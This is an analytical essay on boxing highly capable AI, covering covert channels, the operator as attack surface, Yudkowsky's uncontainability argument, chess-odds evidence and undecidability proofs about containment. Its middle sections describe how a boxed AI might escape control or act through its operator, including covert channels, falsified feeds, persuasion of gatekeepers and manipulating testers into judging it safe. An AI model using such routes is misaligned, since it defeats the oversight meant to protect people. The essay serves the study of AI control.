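# Boxing a Highly Capable AI That Communicates with People by Text, Audio or Video

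## What it means to box an AI, and why the operator is part of the box

AI boxing, which researchers also call confinement or containment, means running an artificial intelligence inside a box, an arrangement meant to limit its effects on the world to a few chosen channels. People propose this when they want an AI's answers but do not know how it would behave if it could act freely. Most of the discussion concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

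A boxed AI might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection. The computer has one screen and one speaker, and one person sits at its keyboard. Her company wants a better battery, so she types questions about battery chemistry and reads or hears the replies. The AI runs in a sandbox, a restricted software environment where a program has no access to other systems. The box includes the sandbox, the walls, the lack of a network connection and the rules about who may enter. Writers on the subject call an AI like this one, built only to answer questions, an oracle.

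A channel is any path by which events inside the box can affect events outside it. The designers provide some channels deliberately, such as the screen and the speaker. A channel they did not intend to provide is called a covert channel. For example, the machine's power consumption changes with its workload, and the delay before each reply varies, so anyone who measures these could in principle read a message in them.

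The operator is the person who receives the AI's output and can act on it, in this case the woman at the keyboard. (In role-play experiments on boxing, this person is called the gatekeeper.) Suppose the AI recommends a particular electrolyte. She believes the recommendation and, from a second computer with a network connection, emails the recipe to a laboratory, where a technician mixes it. The AI has then affected the world outside its computer through her, even though the computer's isolation never failed. The company could prevent this by letting no one act on the AI's output, but then it would not get the battery it wants.

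Security engineers call all the points at which an adversary can influence a system its attack surface. For a boxed AI, this includes the operator's senses and judgement as well as the operating system and the display driver. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) also includes people who never meant to deal with the AI, and says developers should work out which channels could put a message in front of untrained staff. For example, a technician who opens a log file while repairing a disk becomes an operator while reading it.

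According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to affect large events. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy. For example, a computer buried in concrete cannot manipulate anyone.

### Confinement before AI

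Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were AIs capable enough to need boxing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Less obviously, the program might encode the data in the bill for its services, or alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the system's performance. That signal would be noisy, but with a suitable encoding from information theory, the message would get through reliably as long as the program had any effect on performance at all.

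Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He judged the rule "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed listing the channels and blocking each one instead, but conceded that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking was too burdensome, a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could accept a limit on how much information the covert channels could carry. A bill in a suitably restricted format, for instance, would leak only a few bits or tens of bits.

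Much of this carries over to AI, except the assumption that information can flow freely to the program's caller. Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to anyone else, because his scheme exists to protect the caller, who is the customer. In the locked room, the caller is the operator, and the main worry is what the program tells her. Lampson did see that a program could also harm its customer by giving bad results, and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He took some comfort in knowing that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. An operator misled by a capable AI might have the same evidence and see nothing wrong with it.

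His main remedy, which he called masking, does not help with the answers themselves either. In masking, the caller determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This can work for a bill, which the customer may be able to compute in advance from published rates, but an operator who could determine the answer in advance would have no use for the oracle.

### Vinge's prisoner and Chalmers's simulated world

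Twenty years later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge considered confining superhuman AI and rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold such machines within rules or physical barriers, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

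At that ratio, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to think for each day that passes for the masters. The masters bring about the escape themselves by acting on advice that looks worth taking. Vinge regarded mere speed as the weak form of superhuman intelligence and expected the strong form to differ from us far more profoundly.

The story is weak evidence because Vinge does not say what the advice would be, and he leaves out some things the masters could do, such as asking very few questions or ignoring any advice they cannot check. He argues on economic grounds against Drexler's other option, building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. Boxed machines face the same competitive pressure.

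In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a more elaborate box: a simulated world where AI could be created and act freely without affecting ours. People could study the AI there before deciding whether to give it any access to our world. He called the ideal version, in which nothing would get out of the simulation, a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that might follow once AIs design better AIs.

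Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI must affect us in some way to be useful or even interesting to us. At the very least, someone must observe it, and observation carries information from the simulated world into ours, where it affects the observer. If the system were perfectly sealed, its builders could not learn whether the AI inside is benign, which is what they built the simulation to find out.

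The observers can also release the AI, since its builders would presumably keep some means of giving it wider access. Chalmers asked what might lead them to use it. An AI in conversation with them could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who would otherwise die in the coming months. One far beyond human intelligence could work out from human psychology which communications were likely to get it released. Even if the observers refused to talk to it, an AI that had read human texts could model them and behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

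He concluded that a leakproof design must also keep information from leaking *in*. That rules out talking with the AI or giving it data about people, and it means removing, as far as possible, any quirk of the simulation that hints at its makers. Today's language models fail this condition from the start because their developers train them on huge amounts of human writing.

Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He still favoured using them for earlier and weaker systems, because even an imperfect barrier should give people some time to observe an AI before it has any control over events.

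His point about observation is hard to dispute, but his prediction of escape needs more support than he gave it. Even if an AI understands people extremely well, there may be no message that would persuade this particular operator to open this particular box. Those who think nobody can rule out such a message usually argue that human psychology is a rich domain, meaning one too large to search fully and too poorly understood for us to know what can't happen.

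### Through the machine or through the person

The entry on AI boxing at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, separates two questions that are often conflated: can you keep the AI from interacting with the world, and can you keep it from convincing you to let it out?

An AI could break out through the machine by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, stray radio signals or a forgotten cable. Preventing this is a matter for computer security. Sandbox flaws are common, and Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Engineers can repair these flaws as they find them, but no repair to the sandbox changes what the operator does after reading the screen.

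LessWrong's question about the person is too narrow, because an AI could get what it wants without leaving the box. (An AI "wants" a result, in this sense, if it selects its outputs because they lead to that result.) Suppose the operator asks for software to control the new battery, copies the program to an ordinary computer and runs it, and the program does something she did not ask for. She has not opened the box or even considered opening it. The question should therefore be what the AI could bring about through her, including but not limited to its release. A bound on a channel is a justified statement that the AI could not bring about certain outcomes through that channel, however capable it was.

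An AI could influence the operator by three routes:

- A falsified feed consists of sights or sounds presented as a record of the world that do not match it, such as invented camera footage of a fire down the corridor.
- A direct stimulus effect is a change in perception, brain activity or behaviour caused by the physical form of a sight or sound and not by any reasons or information it conveys, as when a flashing light sets off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy.
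- Persuasion changes what the operator believes or decides by means of arguments, appeals, promises or threats.

### How much contact people have with AI in late 2026

The leading AI products of 2026 are far from boxed. Their developers connect them to the internet and offer them to everyone. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to figures from its parent company, Alphabet, reported in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These systems also act without a person to relay their output. An August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describes a browser in which ChatGPT Work, a version of the assistant that carries out tasks, can complete jobs on some websites that require a login while the user does something else.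 For an AI with such access, the operator is only one of several ways to reach the outside world.

More of the contact now happens by voice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The previous voice mode had to wait for the user to fall silent before replying. GPT‑Live can decide many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another tool. It hands harder questions to a more capable model and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. At the launch in July, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. McNeal's *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026) reported that voice use had nearly doubled by November. OpenAI expects voice to become the main way people interact with AI, according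 to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). It has also offered the model to outside developers since September, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

Live video is following more slowly. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, and in November ChatGPT still relied on an older voice model for both. Google's *Gemini Live* describes an assistant that sees through the user's phone camera and highlights objects on the screen. In September Google added a face to its conversational AI, and *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) promised "near real-time visual presence." *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the product combines speech with video generated during the conversation, and adapts lip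 movements and facial expressions across 97 languages. Google is selling it to businesses for customer service and has not released it to consumers.

OpenAI already treats voice as something that can affect the listener. It restricts GPT-Live to predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person, and its system can redirect the model while it is speaking or end a conversation. It also monitors whether users come to rely on the voice emotionally. These measures address impersonation and harm to vulnerable users, which are different problems from the one posed by an AI that chose its words to get something done through the listener.

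Although many AI systems are already connected to the internet, developers still need something like a locked room for testing. Babcock and colleagues accept that containment is not a long-term solution, but value it as a way to study an AI not yet shown to be safe. They argue that an unsafe AI would probably have a motive to falsify the tests or manipulate the testers into believing it is safe. Disconnecting it from the internet would not protect the tests from this. The people who read the results are operators whose judgement matters, because they help decide whether the model is released.

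The question also arises when developers keep a system isolated, perhaps because it did badly in testing or because they think it too capable to release. If they still consult it, the person reading its answers may be its only intended means of affecting the outside world. A setup with one computer, one screen, one speaker and one person is also about the easiest case in which to look for a limit on what an AI can do. An AI that talks to the same person and also has an internet connection can do everything the boxed one can, so its developers could not justify a tighter limit on it.

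## The argument that no bound can be set

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that no one can set a trustworthy bound on what a superintelligence could do through its operator. His briefest version is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of 43 reasons to think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will by default kill everyone. In item 36 of MIRI's current version, he concludes that boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs because "the human operators are not secure systems".

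Item 36 is three short paragraphs long and leaves several steps unstated. Filled in from his other writing, the argument runs like this:

1. To set a bound on what an agent can bring about, you need either to search all of its options or to know laws that rule the outcome out.
2. Human minds are a rich domain, so we can do neither.
3. An agent much more capable than we are searches options that we do not.
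4. We should therefore expect it to find strategies that we would not understand even if we saw them.
5. So we cannot treat the operator as a secure part of the box.

### Narrow domains and rich ones

Tic-tac-toe is the usual example of a domain where superior intelligence is no help. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, which a computer can check in moments, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always get at least a draw. We can therefore be sure that no opponent, however intelligent, will beat a competent player.

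This holds only for the game as a set of rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined a machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The physical game includes everything the machine and the people near it could do.

A rich domain must be too large for us to search fully and too poorly understood for us to rule outcomes out. Chess as a set of rules meets the first condition but not entirely the second, because we can prove that a bishop starting on a light square will never reach a dark one. Chess between two people in a room meets both, because a player can also annoy his opponent, bribe him with candy or swap the pieces when the opponent looks away.

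Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable only within the game, since he knows it won't reach out and upset the pieces. An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than we are. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. But an agent that is less capable than we are overall can also surprise us if it searches where we don't think to look.

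Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because the agent knows facts that we lack and can use them to build strategies that we would not recognise as good. Yudkowsky's example is a medieval person who wants a cooler house. He could understand why running river water over the walls would help, but an accurate drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. According to the entry *Strong uncontainability*, he would not expect the machine to work even if he had imagined its exact blueprint by chance. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that when we don't know all the rules of a domain, we may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the agent can do.

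In item 36 Yudkowsky applies this to people. He notes that we understand brains very poorly and that they are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages. A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, but he thinks we should expect it to win by "magic" in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the human mind. By "magic" he means that we could watch the strategy and still not understand why it worked.

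### Bounds that people have managed to set

People sometimes set bounds on things they have never tried. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the fireball might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would burn off the atmosphere. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory and went ahead. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who tells this story at the start of *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a sceptical talk about AI, says they were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. *Strong uncontainability* gives a similar example from chemistry, where we can believe that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

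Nobody has a law of this kind for conversation. No finding in psychology rules out that a particular person will open a particular door after talking for an hour with an AI far more capable than she is, so the second premise seems right on this point.

The first premise leaves out experience, which is how people judge most risks. Prison governors have no theory of the mind that rules out a prisoner talking his way past the guards, but they know it seldom happens and run prisons on that basis. That experience gives them an estimate for prisoners like the ones they have had, but not a bound, because no prison has records of an inmate far cleverer than all of its guards.

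The second premise is also too sweeping as it stands, because some outcomes are easy to rule out even when the mind in the middle is a rich domain. The operator cannot reveal a password that she never learned, and no message will help her open a safe in a city she can't get to. These limits follow from what she knows and can reach, so they hold however well the AI understands her. Designers can also limit what reaches her, and in the extreme case of a proof-only oracle she would learn only that a machine had checked a proof. (Whether undecidability or chaos theory can turn the second premise into something like a theorem is a separate question.)

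Such limits get weaker as the operator becomes more useful. An operator who can email a recipe to a laboratory can start a chain of events that nobody can list in advance. Yudkowsky says in item 29 of his list that an AGI's outputs pass through the real world, a huge domain that we don't fully know, before they have their real consequences, and that people can't tell by inspecting an output whether those consequences will be good.

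### A quiz about what a superintelligence could do

Some readers think Yudkowsky believes a superintelligence could do anything. He answered them in 2026 with a quiz-show dialogue on LessWrong, left over from his 2024 book drafts. One contestant, Soberskeptic, thinks nobody can know in advance what a superintelligence could do, and mostly answers that it couldn't do the thing in question. The other, Oldhand, knows some computer security.

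Oldhand wins a point in the quiz by answering no when asked whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light without first sending a receiver ahead at a slower speed. He gives two reasons. Our best physics strongly implies that this is impossible, and if it were possible, some civilisation would probably have filled the universe already, yet our solar system looks untouched. Readers disputed the second reason because the sky would also look empty if life hardly ever began. The quiz also treats valid mathematical proofs as unbreakable.

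Several other feats in the quiz are possible, although they sound impossible. They include extracting a secret from a device by observing it from outside and sending signals from a computer with no communications hardware. A superintelligence might also break a rule that its program has been proven to follow, because the proof describes idealised transistors and real ones have physical side effects. Human researchers have already demonstrated attacks of all these kinds. Another question is how small a solar-powered factory could be and still build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, and the answer includes trees and algae.

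Yudkowsky wants these examples to break the habit of concluding that something is impossible because it sounds hard and one can't immediately see how to do it. They serve that purpose well, but they are poor evidence of how often such judgments are wrong, because he chose feats that someone had already achieved. Security researchers also publish successful attacks far more often than failed ones. Oldhand himself gives the first attack only a ten percent chance of working on a randomly chosen device.

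The last question is what a superintelligence could cause in a human mind by talking. Soberskeptic says that people are ornery and can refuse to believe it. Oldhand replies that an AI might steer the conversation so that this refusal leads to a belief it can use, for example that anyone as stubborn as Soberskeptic can safely keep talking to it. The host doesn't say who is right, but points to role-play experiments in which a person plays the AI. One reader objected that the computer attacks became famous because their discoverers showed them working, whereas no one has demonstrated persuasion by a superintelligence. The objection seems fair. The quiz gives good reason to distrust confident claims that a superintelligence couldn't persuade people in this way, but evidence that it could has to come from elsewhere.

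### From "we cannot rule it out" to "we should expect it"

If the first three premises are true, we have no bound. The fourth is a prediction and needs its own support. Suppose a medieval scholar had listed cold air in summer and gold made from lead by chemistry as marvels he could not rule out. He understood both domains badly. Later generations achieved the first and learned why the second would never work. He could not have told them apart from his ignorance alone, and we can't tell from ours whether the case of an operator is like the first or the second.

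Yudkowsky's side has two ways to close this gap. One is the historical argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, even though people in both had the same kind of brain. *Strong uncontainability* also challenges the assumption that we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) makes a similar point with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans up in a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. These examples all come from contests that the cleverer side won. A fair count would also include the things that clever people have wanted for centuries and never got.

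The other way is to count the strategies available to the AI. It needs only one that works, and a rich domain may contain a great many. If there were 300 independent strategies, each with a one percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This result depends on the strategies being independent. If all 300 fail for the same reason, perhaps because the operator follows a written procedure whatever she thinks of the conversation, the overall chance stays close to one percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a superintelligence talking to a well-prepared person.

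In chess, it is reasonable to predict who will win without predicting the moves. Deep Blue's opponents couldn't say where it would move, but they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly all of them, because there was a record of games and the rules clearly allowed it to win. An operator facing the first superintelligence would have no such record, and it's an open question whether the AI could get what it wants by influencing her.

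Even people sympathetic to the argument have put modest numbers on it. Under one working version, we should assign at least a one-in-three chance of uncontainability to any superintelligence with more options than a proof-only oracle. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that an AI has been contained in a sandbox, with no rich output channels, is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent. These figures imply far more risk than an engineer would accept in a bridge, but they fall well short of certainty that the AI would escape.

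The difference matters less to someone deciding whether to switch the AI on. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin about the claim that AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically unlike ours. Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default, but he thinks enough suggestive arguments exist to make it plausible and to justify a lot of effort to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to an unbounded channel, so a developer who wants to rely on the box is responsible for showing that it can contain the AI.

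Critics have also attacked the fourth premise with evidence from current systems. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 review of Yudkowsky's list, objects that most of his argument rests on vague phrases like "sufficiently powerful". The reviewer found AI models much better at security research than the reviewer was, but said they did basically nothing that would have been hard to follow if they had narrated it. That is useful evidence about AI as of last spring, but it doesn't quite answer the claim of strong uncontainability, which concerns strategies that we fail to recognise before anyone supplies the missing facts. The medieval householder could also follow the air conditioner if an engineer explained it to him, but an AI manipulating its operator would have no reason to explain what it was doing.

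A better objection is that people can often check what they could not have invented. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a 2022 survey of eight members of that team, one respondent rejected item 30 of Yudkowsky's list for this reason. Yudkowsky argues there that people could not check in advance any output powerful enough to save the world. The operator in the locked room does not need to understand a new electrolyte to find out whether it makes a better battery, since a laboratory can measure that. But she cannot learn from a battery test what else the recipe might lead to, or how the conversation has changed her own judgement.

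### Whether a person can be insecure in the way that software is

Security engineers call a system secure only if they have a reason to think an attacker can't break it, not just because nobody has yet. By this standard, Yudkowsky is plainly right that human operators aren't secure. His character Oldhand asks what the security condition on a brain would be. It might be never accepting an invalid argument, or never getting into a state that endangers others, and no human meets either condition.

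It's less clear that an attack on a brain would work as well as an attack on a computer. Someone who wants to break into a phone can buy the same model and try thousands of things on it in private. The AI has no copy of the operator to practise on. It may also be able to observe only superficial things about her. Two computers can show identical pixels while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack built for the first will generally fail on the second. Similarly, much of what determines the operator's reactions is hidden from an AI that sees only her typed questions.

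Failure is also worse for the AI. Supporters of AI control, an approach that tries to get useful work out of AIs without trusting them, point out that human testers can try again after a failed attack, whereas an AI caught trying something is probably much worse off. They make this claim about early AIs of roughly human ability and explicitly do not extend it to arbitrarily powerful ones.

Breaking a system is also different from steering it. A bug that crashes a program is much easier to find than one that makes it carry out an attacker's instructions. Similarly, disrupting a person's brain with a seizure is probably far easier than making her cross the room and do a specific thing she doesn't want to do.

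These differences weaken the analogy but don't remove the worry. The operator could well be harder to exploit than a phone and still be the weakest part of the box. The AI doesn't need to control her muscles, because she already knows how to open a door or run a program and might decide to do so for ordinary reasons. It might also have learned a great deal about people in general before it met her.

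Item 36 was among the items that respondents to the DeepMind survey agreed with most, and so was item 28, the claim that a powerful AI searches options that we don't foresee. No respondent commented on either item. The survey warns, though, that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered. A respondent could agree that operators are not secure systems and think that some boxes would still contain an AI.

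### Stephen Hawking's cat

Cegłowski's talk includes a short argument against this view. Suppose that Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants to get his cat into a cat carrier. He is vastly more intelligent than the cat and can study its behaviour for as long as he likes, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski argues that a newly built AI would be in the same position, because it would have no body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He adds that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

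One reply in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) is that an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there. This is a good answer for an AI with an internet connection, but it does not apply to a boxed AI, which could hire only its operator.

Another of MIRI's replies, that people are not cats, does apply to the box. People routinely act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, so it is possible to persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text or speech. Hawking could not sway a cat with reasons, promises or threats, but he could use them with people, and he presumably got his cats into carriers by asking someone to do it. MIRI also notes that force is unnecessary if you have time to condition an animal by rewarding each step towards the behaviour you want. This works even on cats, and an AI that talks to the same operator every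 day would have plenty of time to do it.

Cats leave no written record of how they think, whereas current AIs learn from human writing, so they begin with far more evidence about us than Hawking could have gathered about his cat. It is unclear whether this is enough to predict one particular person. Cegłowski's argument does establish that intelligence needs something to act through, and that a large advantage in ability is useless if the other party doesn't respond to the only signals you can send.

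### A chess program with half its pieces

According to the remaining objection, people do respond to language, but an AI might not be able to do much with a small amount of it. On this view, a chess program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre human, however well it plays, and an AI that may say only five hundred words to one person might be just as badly off. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is very confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

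Chess players have since tested the comparison, and the results depend heavily on the program. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played the engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He was a modest amateur with a rating of about 1100, and his nominal odds of winning a normal game were about one in a million. He won only about 2 percent of games when Stockfish lacked a rook, about half when it lacked both bishops, and about 90 percent when it lacked its queen. For Stockfish, the objection holds at roughly the handicap you might expect.

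Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. This works poorly in a lost position, where the best hope is that the opponent makes a mistake. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has produced engines for this situation, which train against networks that imitate human players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random makes you impossible to exploit, but you have to stop choosing at random to take advantage of another player's habits. Similarly, the engine makes objectively bad moves that people tend to answer wrongly.

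The effect is large. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that one of these engines beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast games that it started without a knight. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura later lost by 9.5 to 4.5 to an engine that started without a rook, and only drew a match of even faster games against one that started without its queen. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), an engine that started without its queen, against opponents who started without a knight, scored over 86 percent in about 300 games. The opponents were strong players, most of them international masters, the rank below grandmaster.

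More time helps the human player. In November 2025, nineteen strong players met in Jerusalem to play the engine in long games with prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by the playing site. Even so, the engine performed about 600 rating points lower than in fast games, a gap that would normally make the stronger player almost certain to win. An international master rated about 2400 would be a fair opponent for it in long games at rook odds.

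*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers a chess engine that can start without both knights and both bishops, half of the pieces that stand behind the pawns. One commenter, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess, played it nine times and got one stalemate before he won. He exchanged pieces whenever he could, until the engine had so few moves left that he could check each one for danger. He concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space than in a small one. The post's author thinks that the public statistics make the engine look stronger than it is, partly because people who start to win move on to a harder setting.

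The objection is right that a severe enough handicap defeats any chess player, but it is hard to know how severe it must be. Titotal, a modest amateur, usually beat Stockfish when it had no queen. Against the Leela engine built for that same handicap, Leela Chess Zero reports that a person needs to be close to an international master just to break even in fast games. The two sets of games differ in pace and probably in other ways, but anyone who had based a safety limit on the Stockfish results would have underestimated the handicap needed. There is also no reason to think that the engines have reached their ceiling. They learned from human play in the aggregate, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that one could in principle study a particular opponent's past games and predict their mistakes.

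The chess community found these break-even points by playing more than a million games, with only ratings and a little prize money at stake. Developers could learn something from similar trials with weaker AIs and volunteer operators, but they could not run such trials with an AI whose first win might be irreversible. Unlike a chess player, the operator also may not know that a game is under way or what would count as losing it, and no handicap corrects this disadvantage.

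## What computability theory and chaos say about a bound

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". One means that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that", which Yudkowsky said was the only way he had ever used the word. Yudkowsky's argument about the operator also falls short of a proof, because it starts from how little we know about people. Other researchers have tried to do better using mathematics, with conflicting results. Some conclude from a theorem about computer programs that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Others conclude from chaos theory that even a superintelligence could not predict a person well enough to control her precisely, which would give the designers of a box part of the bound they want.

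### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the computability argument in a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The 2021 journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, has the same proof and adds some concessions.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" models an AI as a program R that takes in data D about the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. The paper defines containing the AI as stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a checker that examines R and D and determines, always correctly and in finite time, whether running R on D would harm anyone. The paper calls this task the harming problem.

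The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. You can't settle this just by running the program, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program and every input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition behind results of this kind. For any checker that predicts what programs do, you can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the checker must be wrong about that program.

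Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that somebody has built a perfect harm checker.
2. Take any program T and input I, where you want to know whether T stops. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
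4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Without running the new program, give it to the checker. The checker's answer tells you whether T stops.
6. You could do this for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. The perfect harm checker therefore cannot exist.

They prove that the harming problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time in every case. To extend this result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and has at least one harmful operation available. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

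The proof does not depend on the AI being intelligent. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 he proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The same result rules out a perfect checker for harmful spreadsheet macros, provided the macro language can express any program.

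### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a developer usually wants to check only one. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have verified programs as complicated as an operating system.

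Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment is, but the example also illustrates this point. A busy beaver is a simple abstract computer that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops, among all those with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability allows an answer for any given size, and that the method of finding it must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. Their worry about practice is reasonable, since a five-state machine is tiny compared with any modern AI.

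Developers can also restrict what they build. CSER responds to the assumption that an AI can simulate any program by noting that engineers could design one not to run arbitrary subroutines. Melo and colleagues recommend assembling AIs from components and operations already proved to have the desired property. They point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops, so in principle you could test it on every input of a given length. This makes the question decidable, but the testing is impractical because a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, can take roughly 10³⁰¹ values.

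Alfonseca and colleagues reject restriction, arguing that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be narrow. That may be true, but it is an engineering judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

A third option is to refuse to run any program that nobody can verify is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment to include letting every harmless program run, which makes it much harder than only preventing harm. A company could prevent all harm from its AI by never switching it on. Less drastically, a checker could spend a fixed time searching for a proof that a program is safe and reject the program if it finds none. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true. The theorem doesn't rule out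 a checker like this.

Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to outputs. A judge function, a program that approves or rejects each of the AI's outputs, replaces anything it rejects with a harmless dummy output. If the AI always stops, every output that gets through is one the judge approves. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

For a boxed AI with an operator, nearly the whole problem is telling which replies would lead to harm. The harmful step in the proof is a routine that everyone already knows to be harmful, but in the locked room it would be a reply on the screen, and nobody has a list of the replies that lead to harm. Anyone judging the electrolyte recipe would need to work out what the operator and the laboratory would do with it. This would be just as hard if the AI were a trivial program that could print only one of two known recipes. Undecidability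 therefore adds very little to Yudkowsky's premise that human minds are a rich domain, which has to be supported by what we know about people.

The journal version acknowledges that approximate checkers are possible, and that their error rate could at best be arbitrarily small, though never zero. Yampolskiy does not accept partial safety where human survival is at stake. He grants that people can fully verify a fixed program for tic-tac-toe but argues that an advanced AI could at best be safer, never completely safe. Many developers would happily accept an arbitrarily small error rate, but no one knows how to achieve or even measure one for messages from a superintelligence to a person.

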